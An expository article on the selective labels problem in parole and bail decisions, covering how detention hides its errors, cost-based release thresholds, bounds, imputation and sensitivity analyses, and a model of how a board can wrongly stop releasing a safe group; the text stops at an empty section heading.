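# Selective labels and one-sided feedback in judging detention decisions

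## Why a denied release leaves no outcome to check

Parole is the release of a prisoner before the sentence ends, usually under supervision and on conditions, and a parole board decides who gets it. Bail is the release of a defendant who is awaiting trial, and a judge or magistrate decides whether to grant it. In both settings the official has to forecast whether the person, if released, would commit a new crime or, in a bail case, miss court. Von Hirsch (1972), in *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons*, cited an American Bar Foundation survey that found this forecast to be the main consideration in parole decisions. Officials also consider other aims, such as punishment.

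An official can usually find out later whether a forecast was right if the person was released, but not if the person was detained. What a detained person would have done if released at the time of the decision is the counterfactual outcome, and no record contains it. Researchers call the resulting data selective labels because the outcome (the label) exists only for the cases that an earlier decision-maker chose to release. Anyone who tries to learn from such data gets one-sided feedback, because the data include outcomes only for decisions to release.

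### Scores, thresholds and overrides

Many officials now see a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will reoffend or miss court if released. American parole boards have used forecasts since the 1920s, and Illinois has regularly used statistical tables since 1933, according to *Balancing the Costs of Forecasting Errors in Parole Decisions* (Berk, 2011). Two of the best-known current instruments in the United States are COMPAS, a commercial product, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up nine factors and which judges use before trial. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, reports that most such instruments rest on fairly simple statistics. The only machine-learning system it found in use serves Pennsylvania's parole board. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk,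 2016) concluded that the system's forecasts left the board's overall release rate unchanged but apparently altered which prisoners were released.

A score is a probability, and turning it into a decision requires a release threshold, the highest estimated risk at which a decision-maker still releases the defendant. With a threshold of 20 percent, a score of 10 percent amounts to a recommendation to release and a score of 40 percent to a recommendation to detain. Officials can depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. A lenient override releases someone recommended for detention, and a cautious override detains someone recommended for release. Overrides are common. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges followed the recommendation about 70 percent of the time in the first randomized field trial of the PSA.

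Whatever the score says, each case ends up in one of four cells.

| Decision | Person would cause no harm if released | Person would cause harm if released |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Successful release (outcome visible) | Failed release (outcome visible) |
| Detain | Needless detention (outcome missing) | Harm prevented (outcome missing) |

A failed release is a release followed by the harm that the decision was meant to prevent, such as a new violent crime. A needless detention is the detention of someone who would not have caused that harm if released. Many papers, including Berk's, call a needless detention a false positive, but some use that term for a failed release.

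Suppose a board hears 1,000 cases, releases 600 people, and 120 of them fail. Its records then contain three numbers: 480 successes, 120 failures and 400 people still in prison. The 400 belong to the bottom row, but nothing in the files divides them between its two cells. All 400 might have been harmless, or none, and the records would be the same. (The top row has flaws of its own. Many crimes never reach the police, so some apparent successes are failures that nobody recorded.)

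A good decision can still result in either error. A board that releases a man at 5 percent risk may have judged well even if he then assaults someone, and a board that detains a man at 60 percent risk may have judged well even if he would have harmed no one. The two terms describe how a case turns out, or would have turned out, rather than the quality of the board's reasoning.

### How the cost of each error sets the threshold

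A board can avoid every failed release by releasing nobody, or avoid every needless detention by releasing everybody. Berk argues from these extremes that any policy in between trades one error against the other, and that the right balance depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. He complains that forecasters have almost always treated the two as equally bad without saying so.

The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance that a person will cause harm if released, *F* the cost of a failed release and *N* the cost of a needless detention, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Releasing the person has an expected cost of *pF*. Detaining them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*N*. Release is the cheaper choice when *pF* is less than (1 − *p*)*N*, which is to say when

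*p* < *N* / (*N* + *F*).

The right-hand side is the release threshold. It is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, 20 percent if a failed release is four times as bad as a needless detention, and about 9 percent if it is ten times as bad.

The criminal law's traditional maxim prefers that ten guilty people go free rather than that one innocent person suffer. Alan Dershowitz, a law professor at Harvard, warned in The New York Review of Books in 1969 that anyone who wanted to catch a good share of future violent offenders would have to reverse the maxim and confine ten harmless people rather than release one dangerous one. This is because serious violence is rare even among people with criminal records. Von Hirsch describes a California study of young offenders in which only 2.4 percent returned to custody for a violent offense within 15 months of release. The more hopeful of two projections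 from those data was a formula that would identify about half of the violent offenders but wrongly flag eight people for each one it flagged correctly. Detaining everyone such a formula flags makes sense only to someone who thinks a failed release is more than eight times as bad as a needless detention.

Data cannot determine what the ratio between the two errors should be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and Berk's argument leads to a similar conclusion. But a board might reasonably want to know what ratio it is accepting in practice, which requires counting both errors. Berk writes that past cases can serve as training data because their decisions and later outcomes can be known, but this is true only of the people the board released. The board has no outcome for the people it didn't release, so it can count how many people it wrongly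 released but has to guess how many it wrongly detained.

### One hundred overrides in each direction

Suppose an official uses a score with a threshold of 20 percent. Over several years, the official makes 100 lenient overrides, all for prisoners scored at 40 percent, and 100 cautious overrides, all for prisoners scored at 10 percent.

Of the first hundred, 35 go on to commit the kind of crime the board feared. Each failure is recorded with a name and a date, so a reviewer can pull the 35 files and look for what the official missed. The reviewer can also check the score, which implied about 40 failures. In a group of 100, the difference between 35 and 40 is well within ordinary chance. The official can also point by name to the 65 who stayed out of trouble.

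If the scores are right, about 10 of the second hundred would have committed such a crime, and the official has held the other 90 or so needlessly. That is more than twice the number of failed releases. Nobody can identify any of the 90, because their files look just like those of the 10.

A threshold of 20 percent implies that a failed release is four times as bad as a needless detention, so both sets of overrides can be measured on one scale of harm, with a needless detention counting as 1 and a failed release as 4. The lenient overrides caused a harm of 140 (35 failures at 4 each), where detaining the same people would have caused 65. The cautious overrides caused 90, where releasing the same people would have caused about 40. By the board's own standard, both were mistakes on the whole, with an excess harm of 75 for the lenient overrides and about 50 for the cautious ones. The figure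 of 75 is based on what people did after release, but the figure of 50 relies on the scores being accurate.

The official could reply that these hundred prisoners were riskier than the 10 percent estimate. Perhaps each had written a threatening letter, or had said something at the hearing that frightened the board. Facts like these, which the decision-maker saw and used but which are missing from the researcher's data, are called unobservables. If they were good evidence and the group's true risk was 50 percent, the official held 50 people needlessly but prevented 50 crimes, and the cautious overrides were well justified. The reply may also be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that human judges pick up useful facts that a score leaves out, but also react to demeanor and other cues that predict little. Either way, the records show 100 people in custody and no outcomes, so a researcher can't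 tell from them whether the official was perceptive or timid.

The condition "if the scores are right" also assumes a lot. A score is calibrated if, among people scored at 10 percent, close to 10 percent fail. Very few validation studies report on calibration, according to the same review, and those that do can check it only on people who were released. To apply the measured failure rate to people in prison, one has to assume that they resemble released people with the same score, which the official denies. Without that assumption, statistical bounds can give a range for the missing outcomes instead of a single number.

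### What can be known of a group and of a person

A risk score describes a class of people, as the better instruments have always made clear. The report that an Illinois prison actuary wrote for each parole hearing ended with the percentage of the inmate's class expected to violate parole, but made no forecast about the inmate himself. Shah's *Dangerousness and Mental Illness*, a chapter from the late 1970s, describes a Mr. Smith who belongs to a group with a 70 percent chance of serious reoffending. That figure doesn't show whether Mr. Smith is among the 70 percent who will reoffend or the 30 percent who won't.

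The board can find out whether Mr. Smith would do harm only if it releases him. If it detains him, the only evidence that he would have done no harm is the average for his group, even though there can be good evidence for a claim such as "about 90 of these 100 people would have done no harm." Laqueur and Copus (2024), for example, conclude from parole records that many people whom boards refuse to release pose a low risk, but this finding would not let any one of them prove that the refusal was a mistake. By contrast, the victim of a failed release can point to the specific decision that freed the man responsible.

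Even with better psychology, we could not fully know what a detained person would have done if released. Von Hirsch argued that violence is less a quality of certain people than something that may or may not break out in a crisis, depending on what the victim, the bystanders and the police do. If so, whether the detained person would have been violent depends partly on how other people would have acted in encounters that never took place.

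### Why later conduct is not the missing outcome

Officials can observe the people they detain, but how a prisoner behaves in prison is weak evidence of what he would have done if released. Prison removes most of the situations in which the feared crime could happen and adds others that exist nowhere else. Shah reviewed the psychological research of the time and found that behavior depends on the interaction between a person and a setting. He cited work on former mental patients whose adjustment after leaving hospital depended on where they lived, jobs and family support, and was poorly predicted by their behavior on the ward. Von Hirsch adds that confinement suppresses or distorts the conduct a board would need to see to judge when someone has stopped being dangerous.

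Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes a study in which he and Joseph Cocozza followed New York defendants whom courts had found unfit to stand trial on felony charges. Court psychiatrists had judged some of them dangerous and others not. During their first stay in hospital, 42 percent of the "dangerous" group and 36 percent of the others were assaultive. Among those who later returned to the community, police arrested 14 percent of the "dangerous" group (13 of 96) and 16 percent of the others (11 of 70) for a violent crime. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Someone who used the ward records to predict behavior outside would have expected about two people in five to be violent, whereas police arrested about one in seven for a violent crime. The two measures are not equivalent, since staff see most assaults on a ward and police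 make arrests for only some of those outside. We also can't tell from the group figures whether the patients who fought in hospital were the ones whom police later arrested. Conduct in hospital may well be useful as some evidence for a forecast of violence in the community, but it is not the outcome being forecast.

If a board denies a man release at 40 and frees him at 45, his conduct afterward does not show whether he would have stayed out of trouble at 40, or whether the board was right to hold him. He is older by then. Treatment may have helped him, or prison may have made things worse, as some of the studies that von Hirsch mentions suggest.

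Comparisons of reoffending rates also depend on how long each person was at liberty. Harry Kozol and colleagues, at a Massachusetts center for dangerous offenders, reported a violent reoffending rate of 8 percent among 386 patients they had recommended for release, and 34.7 percent among 49 patients who went free although the team considered them dangerous. Steadman objected that the periods at risk were not comparable. Of the 386, 82 had first spent an average of 43 months in treatment, which left them only 5 to 11 months at liberty within the follow-up. The 18 treated patients in the other group had 18 to 24 months. The gap in reoffending may be real, but part of it could be due to the extra time. Researchers have also studied prisoners who were refused release but went free soon afterward because their sentences expired. Their outcomes are closer to what would have happened had release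 been granted.

In bail cases, the trial result is another false substitute for the missing outcome. An acquittal bears on what the defendant did before the arrest and doesn't show what he would have done if released while waiting for trial.

### Early statements of the problem

Critics of detention recognized this problem long before anyone spoke of selective labels. Dershowitz's 1969 essay responded to President Nixon's proposal to hold dangerous defendants before trial. Its main argument was that preventive detention always seems to work well, because such a system will "display its meager successes in preventing crime while it hides its frequent errors." Dershowitz drew the argument from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who wrongly predicts violence almost never learns of the mistake, because the patient is locked up, but one who wrongly predicts that a patient is safe often reads about it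 in the newspaper. He wrote that this leads to the working rule "When in doubt, don't let him out." He expected judges to follow the same rule and not to improve with experience, just as a blindfolded dart thrower doesn't improve without being told where the darts land.

The essay also makes an early attempt to estimate the hidden error. A Senate subcommittee had considered the records of two trial judges in Washington. The strict one detained 144 of 285 defendants, and 12 of those he released faced new charges before trial. The lenient one detained 46 of 226, and 16 of those he released faced new charges. Dershowitz concluded that the strict judge had confined almost a hundred more people to prevent about four crimes. That overstates the difference, because the strict judge also had more defendants. Per hundred defendants, he detained about 30 more and had about 3 fewer new charges, or roughly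 ten extra detentions for each charge avoided. This estimate still assumes that the two judges saw similar defendants, and because it compares groups, it can't identify which of the 144 could safely have been released.

In "The Law of Dangerousness" (1970), which von Hirsch quotes at length, Dershowitz reported finding fewer than a dozen studies that had followed up psychiatrists' predictions of antisocial conduct. These studies suggested numerous wrong predictions of violence for every correct one. Von Hirsch took up the argument in 1972 and added that overpredicting is safer for an official's career, because the public will blame the official for releasing someone who then kills but not for holding someone harmless.

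Steadman began his chapter with an example of this kind of blame. Four defendants from Albany County, New York, had passed through the state's hospitals, and within a year the local paper counted two alleged murders, a suicide and a courtroom tirade. Its editorial questioned whether the people running the state's mental health programs were qualified for their jobs. Nobody could write a similar editorial about patients who were kept locked up unnecessarily. Steadman thought psychiatrists' poor record at prediction was "masked" partly by "the lack of opportunities to observe the many false positives" and partly by the rarity of violence among patients of any kind. His own evidence came from one of the few opportunities to observe them. After the Supreme Court's *Baxstrom* decision of 1966, New York had to move patients out of maximum-security hospitals, and most of them turned out not to be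 assaultive.

Dershowitz and von Hirsch made two claims that need separate support. The first, that detention conceals its errors, follows from the four-cell table and hardly needs evidence. The second is a prediction that officials will keep widening the category of people they detain as failed releases pile up and needless detentions stay out of sight. Von Hirsch argued for it from the incentives officials face. Dershowitz offered the strict Washington judge as a sign that it was already happening, but the figures cover only one point in time and would be the same if the judge had been just as strict since his first day in court.

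## What can be inferred when only released people have outcomes

Statisticians describe each case with four symbols. *X* is everything the researcher's data contain about the person, such as age, charge and past convictions. *U* is everything about the person that the data leave out. *D* is the decision, 1 for release and 0 for detention. *Y*(1) is what the person would do if released, 1 for the feared harm and 0 for no harm. Researchers see *Y*(1) only for people who were released, and for those who were detained it is a counterfactual outcome.

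Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. They also proposed contraction, a method that uses differences between judges to compare a model with the judges. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem more generally, as the difficulty of evaluating a new decision system with data from the system it is supposed to improve.

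Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the recorded outcome as *D* × *Y*(1), in slightly different notation. This product is zero both for released people who do no harm and for everyone who is detained, so a researcher who treats the two zeros alike counts every detained person as safe.

Leaving out the detained avoids that mistake but changes which failure rate the model estimates. A model trained on released people estimates P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the failure rate among people with features *X* whom an official chose to release, but a board deciding a new case needs P(*Y*(1) = 1 | *X*), the failure rate if everyone with those features were released.

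### Bounds that need no assumptions

Suppose a parole board hears 1,000 candidates and releases 300, of whom 60 fail. Let *q* be the unknown share of the other 700 who would have failed. If the board had released everyone, the failure rate would have been

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × *q* = 0.06 + 0.7*q*.

We know only that *q* lies between 0 and 1, so the failure rate lies between 6 and 76 percent. The number of needless detentions, 700 × (1 − *q*), can be anywhere from 0 to 700.

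The range for the failure rate is 70 points wide because the board detained 70 percent of the candidates. A board with 100,000 cases and the same rates would have the same range, since the extra cases would add no outcomes for detained people. If the board had released 900 of the 1,000 candidates, the range would be 10 points wide. The econometrician Charles Manski worked out bounds of this type from 1989 onward, and Rambachan and colleagues use them as the extreme case in which the researcher assumes nothing.

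Researchers can also calculate the bounds separately for different kinds of cases, such as the half of candidates with lower risk scores and the half with higher ones.

| | Lower scores | Higher scores | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Released | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Failed after release | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Failure rate among the released | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| Detained | 260 | 440 | 700 |
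| Possible failure rate if all were released | 7.2–59.2% | 4.8–92.8% | 6–76% |

Released people with higher scores failed far more often than those with lower scores. But the board released so few higher-scoring people that the records don't rule out that the higher-scoring group is safer as a whole. Few people would believe that, but rejecting it requires an assumption about how the people kept in prison would have behaved if released.

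### Assuming there are no unobservables

The most common assumption is that detained people would have failed at the same rate as released people with the same recorded features. In the symbols above, once we know *X*, the decision *D* gives no further information about *Y*(1). This assumption is called ignorability, unconfoundedness or missing at random.

Researchers can then use the released cases to fill in the missing outcomes, which is called imputation. In the example, 15 percent of the 260 detained people with lower scores would have failed (39 people), as would 40 percent of the 440 with higher scores (176 people). That makes 215 of the 700 detained people, which leaves 485 needless detentions. If everyone had been released, the failure rate would have been 27.5 percent. An analyst who ignored the scores and applied the released group's overall failure rate of 20 percent to the detained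 would have counted 560 needless detentions, 75 too many.

Reweighting the released people gives the same estimate. The board released 60 of the 500 people with higher scores and 240 of the 500 with lower scores, so each released person counts as 500/60, or about 8.3 people, in the first group and 500/240, or about 2.1, in the second. The 24 failures among higher scorers then count as 200 and the 36 among lower scorers as 75, for a total of 275 failures per 1,000 people. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting because each weight is 1 divided by the chance of release.

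The large weights make the estimate imprecise. With only 60 cases, an observed failure rate of 40 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 28 to 52 percent. For the 440 detained people with higher scores, the two ends of that range differ by more than 100 needless detentions. More data would reduce this sampling error but would not show whether the assumption is right. The assumption implies that nothing the board learned at the hearing, beyond what the file contains, helped it tell dangerous candidates from harmless ones.

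### How a validated model can misjudge the detained

Suppose 100 people have identical records in a researcher's data, so any model using those data must give them all the same score. Half have written a threatening letter, which the board has read but the data omit. Those who wrote a letter have a 50 percent risk, and the others have a 10 percent risk. The board releases most of those without a letter and detains most of those with one.

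| | No letter (10% risk) | Letter (50% risk) | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 40 people | 10 people | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Detained | 10 people | 40 people | 21 of 50 (42%) |

A model trained on the released people will predict an 18 percent failure rate. If the researcher checks it against other released people from the same board, about 18 percent of them will fail, and the model will look calibrated. But its prediction is 24 points too low for the detained people. Someone who used it to estimate needless detentions would count 41 among the 50 detained people, when the true number is 29.

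The error can also go the other way. Suppose the example involved a nervous manner at the hearing instead of the letter, and that nervous people had a 10 percent risk of failing and confident people a 50 percent risk. A board that distrusts nervousness might release 40 confident people and 10 nervous ones. Then 42 percent of the released would fail, but only 18 percent of the detained would fail if released, so the model would overstate the risk of the detained.

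A board that misreads no one could also happen to detain less dangerous people, if it detains them for reasons such as punishment. If the hidden fact is unrelated to harm, released and detained people have the same risk and the model is right about both. Validation on released people looks equally good in all these situations. A researcher therefore needs some reason to think officials' private information was useful, useless or misleading before deciding which way the model is likely to err.

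### Kinds of case that nobody releases

Imputation and reweighting also require overlap, which means that officials release at least some cases of every kind. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable here, even when the data contain everything the officials saw. Officials decide by predicting the same outcome the researcher wants to know. When they are confident that a certain kind of defendant is dangerous, they detain everyone of that kind, so the data include no outcomes for that group. The law can have the same effect. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

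Suppose a rule of this kind covers 100 of the 440 detained people with higher scores. Their chance of release is zero, so no reweighting of the released people can represent them. A statistical model will still produce a risk estimate for them, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of people. If we assume no unobservables for everyone else and nothing about these 100, the number of needless detentions lies between 425 and 525, rather than at the single figure of 485.

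De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement among officials in place of the missing outcome. Every decision is on record, so a researcher can train a model to predict decisions without a selective labels problem. If the model puts the chance of release, the decision that reveals the outcome, below a small threshold such as 5 percent, the researcher adds the case to the training data and uses the officials' prediction as its outcome. The researcher then reweights to deal with the remaining cases, again assuming that there are no unobservables.

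The researchers tested the idea on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Hotline workers either "screen in" a call for investigation or screen it out, and the researchers could see whether a child was later placed outside the home only for screened-in calls. On the real data, adding the substitute outcomes made no difference to the model's overall performance, probably because workers' decisions to screen out were seldom predictable with high confidence. The researchers then altered the data so that workers correctly screened out a large group of harmless calls. A model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on this group, but testing it only on calls with observed outcomes didn't reveal the problem. Adding the substitute outcomes largely fixed it. However, the altered data made the experts right by construction, so this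 test can't show how often real experts are right when they agree.

Agreement also has a different meaning when the method is moved from hotlines to prisons, because the method labels calls safe if hotline workers all screen them out but labels defendants dangerous if judges all detain them. In the example, it would label all 100 people whom the board never releases as people who would have failed. That gives 425 needless detentions, the lowest figure in the range. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention defendants who are ineligible for bail as a possible use of the method, but this seems to be a poor fit because, if the law forbids release, the judges' agreement shows only that they followed the law.

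De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a fuller version for the usual situation in which only one expert sees each case. It estimates how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction, to separate real agreement among many experts from the habits of one or two. They warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that observed data alone cannot settle whether they do. They suggest comparing how the method would treat different demographic groups, which can provide a warning sign but not conclusive evidence. Shared mistakes are a particularly serious danger in detention decisions, because if decision-makers believe a certain type of prisoner is too dangerous to release, no one can collect the outcomes that could disprove that belief.

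### Limiting how different the detained can be

In a sensitivity analysis, a researcher assumes a limit on how much detained people differ from released people who look the same on paper. Rambachan and colleagues limit the gap between the failure rates of detained and released people with the same features. Setting the gap to zero amounts to assuming no unobservables, and allowing any possible gap gives the assumption-free range. Other methods limit how strongly hidden facts could have influenced past decisions, but Rambachan and colleagues think such limits are hard to judge when many different people made those decisions.

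*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses a limit on how much the odds of failure can differ between detained and released people with the same features. The odds are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success. With a limit of Γ, the odds for the detained are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for the released. If half of the released fail, their odds are 1. With Γ = 2, the odds for the detained are then between 1/2 and 2, so their failure rate is between one third and two thirds. Applying the same limit to each score group in the parole example gives the following ranges.

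| Limit on the odds (Γ) | Failure rate if all were released | Needless detentions among 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no unobservables) | 27.5% | 485 |
| 2 | 19–38% | 381–569 |
| 3 | 15–44% | 317–606 |
| No limit | 6–76% | 0–700 |

The ranges would be even wider if they accounted for sampling error in the failure rates among the released. If the researcher is also confident that the detained are at least as risky as they look on paper, the upper end of each range becomes 485. With Γ = 2, the number of needless detentions then lies between 381 and 485.

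Researchers can't learn the right value of Γ from the data, but they can calculate how large it must be to overturn a conclusion. In the example, most of the 700 detentions are needless unless the odds of failure among the detained are more than about 2.4 times those of similar released people. Rambachan and colleagues calculated a "breakdown" level of this kind for credit scores at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unobservables suggested that one score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and the breakdown level is the hidden difference that would eliminate this gap. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can then argue about whether a hidden difference of that size is plausible.

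Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, tried to avoid choosing a single limit. They studied 165,000 cases of nonviolent offenses in a large American city. Judges released 69 percent of defendants without payment and required bail for the rest, and 13 percent of all defendants missed a court date. The researchers assumed that every defendant had an unobserved risk factor that could affect both the judge's decision and the chance of missing court. They grouped the cases by estimated risk, let the factor's influence vary smoothly from one group to the next, and calculated which values fitted the data. This gave them a range of plausible rates of missed court dates for each possible release policy.

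For policies that released almost everyone, the ordinary estimate, which assumes no unobservables, fell below the range. Judges had presumably required bail from people riskier than their files suggested, so the ordinary estimate predicted too few missed court dates. The estimate was too high for policies that required bail from almost everyone, because the researchers had to predict how defendants released without payment would behave under bail using evidence from the riskier people who had actually faced it. The ranges grew wider the further a policy departed from what judges had done. Even so, some policies released more people than the judges did and had fewer missed court dates.

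To test the method, the researchers created artificial cases with known outcomes and hid most of the defendants' features from the analysis. The method's ranges contained the true answer whether the analysis used only age, age and gender, or age, gender and past missed court dates. An older method, which assumed the hidden factor could double or triple the odds of bail and of missing court, often missed the true answer.

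This success depends on the form of the model. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no free lunch" and that an unsuitable model would produce poor ranges. They also required the hidden factor to raise both the chance of bail and the chance of missing court, which assumes that judges' private information was useful. Their results therefore can't be evidence that it was. If a board distrusted nervous but harmless people, the method would correct in the wrong direction.

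Outside information can sometimes replace a guess about the hidden difference. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, studied medical tests, where a doctor learns whether a patient has a disease only by testing for it. They assumed that the overall rate of the disease is known, and that doctors depart from purely risk-based testing only because of certain features. If we knew that 30 percent of all 1,000 parole candidates would fail if released, we could conclude, without assuming anything about what the board knew, that 240 of the detained would fail and 460 detentions were needless. Health agencies may know how common a cancer is, but a parole board rarely knows how often its candidates would fail if it released them all.

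Rambachan and colleagues also consider proxy outcomes, such as credit card default when mortgage default is unobserved. A proxy works in their framework if it matches the true outcome as often for rejected applicants as for accepted ones. The nearest equivalent for detained people is conduct in custody, but Steadman's hospital patients showed that this can be a poor guide to violence outside. Random assignment of cases to judges can also narrow the bounds.

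### What the choice of assumption does to a bail model

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) measured how much these choices matter in practice. The study used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020 and trained three types of model to predict whether a defendant would miss court. About 3.8 percent of all defendants did, but only 0.01 percent of those denied bail, since the jail brought them to court. The paper calls the outcomes of defendants denied bail indeterminate labels, because they reflect the detention and not the defendant's own choice. It compared five ways of handling these labels.

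| Treatment of detained defendants | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | They would all have come to court if released |
| Record them all as failures | None of them would have come to court |
| Leave them out | They are missing at random |
| Leave them out and reweight the rest | Overlap, and no unobservables |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | Similar files mean similar behavior |

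The first two treatments give the two ends of the assumption-free range. In the parole example, keeping the recorded outcomes would count all 700 detentions as needless, and recording failures instead would count none of them as needless. Steging and Zbiegień consider both treatments questionable for prediction but suggest that they could serve as bounds. Keeping the recorded outcomes also perversely trains a model to predict that people resembling those whom judges refused to release are especially reliable.

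The predictions depended more on how missing outcomes were handled than on the type of model. Reweighting was the exception, because it gave almost the same predictions as leaving out the detained defendants. One likely reason is that reweighting changes the mix of released cases but not the failure rate within each kind of case, and a model that already uses the defendants' features gains little from a different mix. Reweighting also doesn't correct for differences between released and detained defendants that the data don't record. So a developer who reports having "corrected for selection" by reweighting may have barely changed the predictions.

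Accuracy scores didn't help in choosing between the treatments. On a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is no better than chance, every combination of model and treatment scored between about 10 and 11.5 on defendants with known outcomes. The scores are weak and almost equal, even though the treatments imply very different things about detained people. The researchers also had to decide which outcomes to count as indeterminate. They included cases where the defendant didn't pay the bail a judge had set, because most of those defendants stayed in jail, though one could argue that the judge had granted them release.

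The paper also raises a legal objection to any such imputation. A defendant can dispute a record of having missed court, but not an imputed record of what would have happened if the judge had released them.

### Comparing rules without knowing the missing outcomes

Sometimes a decision-maker needs to know only which of two rules is better. The records are occasionally enough to determine this even when they leave the failure rate very uncertain, but often they aren't. In Mansouri's example, outcomes are known for a quarter of a population, half of them good and half bad. One model always predicts a good outcome and another always predicts a bad one, so they perform equally well on the records. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the first model is wrong about 12.5 percent of the population and the second about 87.5 percent. If all the hidden outcomes are bad, the figures are reversed.

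Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show when decision rules can be compared despite missing outcomes. They study the frontier between fairness and accuracy, which consists of the rules that cannot be made fairer, or more accurate for one group, without getting worse in another respect. To test whether an existing rule is on this frontier, they assume that it would have been right in every case with a missing outcome. If another rule still makes fewer errors for both groups and is at least as fair, it will do so whatever the missing outcomes are.

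Suppose the current rule would detain 100 people whom an alternative rule would release. Judges released 70 of them, of whom 60 did no harm and 10 failed. We don't know how the other 30 would have behaved if released. The best case for the current rule is that all 30 would have failed. Even then, the current rule would be wrong about 60 people and the alternative about 40, so the alternative makes at least 20 fewer errors. If judges had released only 40 of the 100, and the same proportion had failed, the 60 unknown outcomes could have reversed the result.

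This guarantee treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose a failed release is four times as bad as a needless detention. If all 30 would have failed, which is the best case for the current rule, it does a harm of 60 and the alternative a harm of 160. If none of the 30 would have failed, the current rule does a harm of 90 and the alternative 40. We can therefore no longer tell from the records which rule is better. Liu and colleagues can handle unequal weights only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that there is overlap. Even with equal weights, their guarantee excludes kinds of case that judges never release. Their October 2026 draft describes applications to real data as still under development.

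When the comparison remains unresolved, the remedy is to obtain some of the missing outcomes. Mansouri chooses which to obtain first by ranking them by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of obtaining it. A case ranks high if its outcome is hard to predict and would greatly change the measured size of the model's worst errors. In experiments with loans whose repayment outcomes were known but temporarily hidden, revealing about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 16 percent when cases were chosen at random. The method assumes that the hidden outcomes already exist somewhere, as when a hospital can trace patients who later received care elsewhere, but no such record exists for someone in prison.

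## Mathematical models of learning from released cases only

A board records every decision but learns an outcome only when it releases someone. If it uses past outcomes to decide whom to release next, a few early releases that happen to turn out badly can lead it to stop releasing similar people, and it then never gets the outcomes that would have corrected its estimate of their risk.

### How a board can close a safe group for good

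Suppose a parole board is considering a group of prisoners, such as people of a certain age with a certain kind of record, whose true failure rate is 10 percent. The board's release threshold is 15 percent, so by its own standard it should release all of them. It starts with a belief that statisticians write as Beta(1, 9), which has the same weight as having already seen 1 failure and 9 successes. After *n* releases and *k* failures, the board's estimate of the failure rate is

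(1 + *k*) / (10 + *n*).

The first estimate is 1/10, which is correct. The board then releases members of the group one at a time as long as the estimate is at most 15 percent.

If the first person fails, the estimate rises to 2/11, or 18.2 percent, and the board stops releasing anyone from the group. The board also stops if the first failure comes on the second or third release, because the estimate becomes 16.7 or 15.4 percent. If the first failure comes on the fourth release, the estimate is only 14.3 percent and the board keeps releasing people. The chance of at least one failure in the first three releases is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. A board that sees no failures in those three will still stop if it sees two by the ninth release, which happens in another 8 percent of all cases. By the ninth release, the board has stopped releasing people from about 35 percent of such groups.

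The table compares this safe group with a dangerous group whose true failure rate is 30 percent. The board starts with the same belief about both.

| Releases | Failures by then that close the group | Chance of closure, true rate 10% | Chance of closure, true rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 27% | 66% |
| 9 | 2 | 35% | 86% |
| 16 | 3 | 40% | 94% |
| 23 | 4 | 43% | 97% |
| No limit | | about 50% | 100% |

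The board is wrong about the dangerous group at first, but it keeps releasing people from that group and seeing failures until it corrects the mistake. Once the board stops releasing people from a safe group, it sees no more outcomes for that group. If the first release failed, the estimate stays at 18.2 percent no matter how many more candidates come up. The board will detain all of the next 1,000, about 900 of them needlessly, and its records will contain no evidence of the mistake.

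If failure rates really vary between groups as Beta(1, 9) describes, the groups whose first release fails have an average failure rate of 18.2 percent, so the board is right to choose detention if it cares only about the next case. But about 46 percent of those groups have a true rate below 15 percent. The board never finds out which ones, because it gives no weight to what it would learn from another release about later candidates.

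This kind of lock-in depends on the board having little evidence. If its starting belief had the weight of 100 earlier cases instead of 10, the board would close only about 1 percent of groups with a true rate of 10 percent. Even with the weight of 10 cases, it would close only about 6 percent of groups with a true rate of 2 percent. The risk is greatest for groups that are new, small or close to the threshold, and a board that sorts prisoners into many narrow categories will have more of these groups.

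Most closures happen early, so in this model excess caution persists but does not keep growing. It could keep growing if the true rates changed over time, because a board would notice an open group becoming more dangerous but not a closed group becoming safer.

### The hot stove effect

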